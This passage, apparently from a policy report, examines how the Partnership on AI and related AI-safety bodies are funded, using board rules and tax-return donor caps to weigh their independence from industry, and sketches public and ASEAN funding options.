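The Partnership on AI openly takes money from industry. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft initially gave it multi-year grants, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Companies that join as partners contribute annually. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts their share of revenue at 53 per cent and that of foundations at 47 per cent.

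Several rules are meant to keep the companies from controlling Partnership on AI's work. Their main contributions are not tied to a project. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and directors do not decide what individual studies conclude. The companies do not have a majority on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. *Our Team* lists directors from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities. The Partnership also discloses possible conflicts in its research. In one study, *Funding Disclosure* names Apple as a contributor.

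According to the tax return, 17 of the 19 voting directors in 2024 were independent. This is limited evidence of independence, because the tax definition mainly concerns directors' financial dealings with the charity. An employee of a company that donates to the charity can still count as independent.

The same return shows the most that the Partnership's largest private donor could have given. To keep its status, a charity of this kind must normally show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and it can count each private donor's gifts towards that third only up to 2 per cent of its total support over five years. The Partnership's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the cap was about $0.7 million per donor. The amounts donors gave above the cap totalled $15.0 million. If one donor had given all of that excess, its gifts would have totalled $15.7 million,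 or 45 per cent of the Partnership's support. The real figure is probably much lower, because several companies contribute. The Partnership therefore depends less on any single private donor than IASEAI appears to, although many of its donors have a commercial interest in what it recommends.

The Partnership's annual report includes work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to products that some of its corporate partners sell. The Partnership takes company money, but its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, has still asked for independent testing before release. Some AI companies also support testing, so her request does not show that the Partnership would back a rule they all opposed. A call for strict liability would be better evidence of that.

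The industry and philanthropic camps overlap. The Partnership on AI's members include CHAI, Concordia AI, The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute, and one of its older web pages lists Luminate as a funder. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a research fund that is linked to this association of leading AI companies, counts Packard and Tallinn among its philanthropic backers, and is administered by a separate organisation. The fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* allows applicants to criticise its funders. Donors to conferences and dialogues could usefully make the same promise.

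Public money would reduce the dependence on donors and companies, but it has drawbacks. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment research programme pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects taxpayers, but a small non-profit has to pay its staff before the money arrives. Milestones also suit an experiment better than a series of confidential meetings. An intermediary that depends on a ministry's money may hesitate to criticise the ministry, and a new majority in the legislature can cut off its funding, as happened to the US Office of Technology Assessment.

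ASEAN's members could fund its AI safety network through equal contributions, as they already do for its main secretariat. They have yet to announce the network's funding. If each of the eleven countries paid $100,000 a year, the network would receive $1.1 million, ten times Luminate's grant to AI Safety Asia. Each would provide about 9 per cent of the budget, so the network could survive if one stopped paying.
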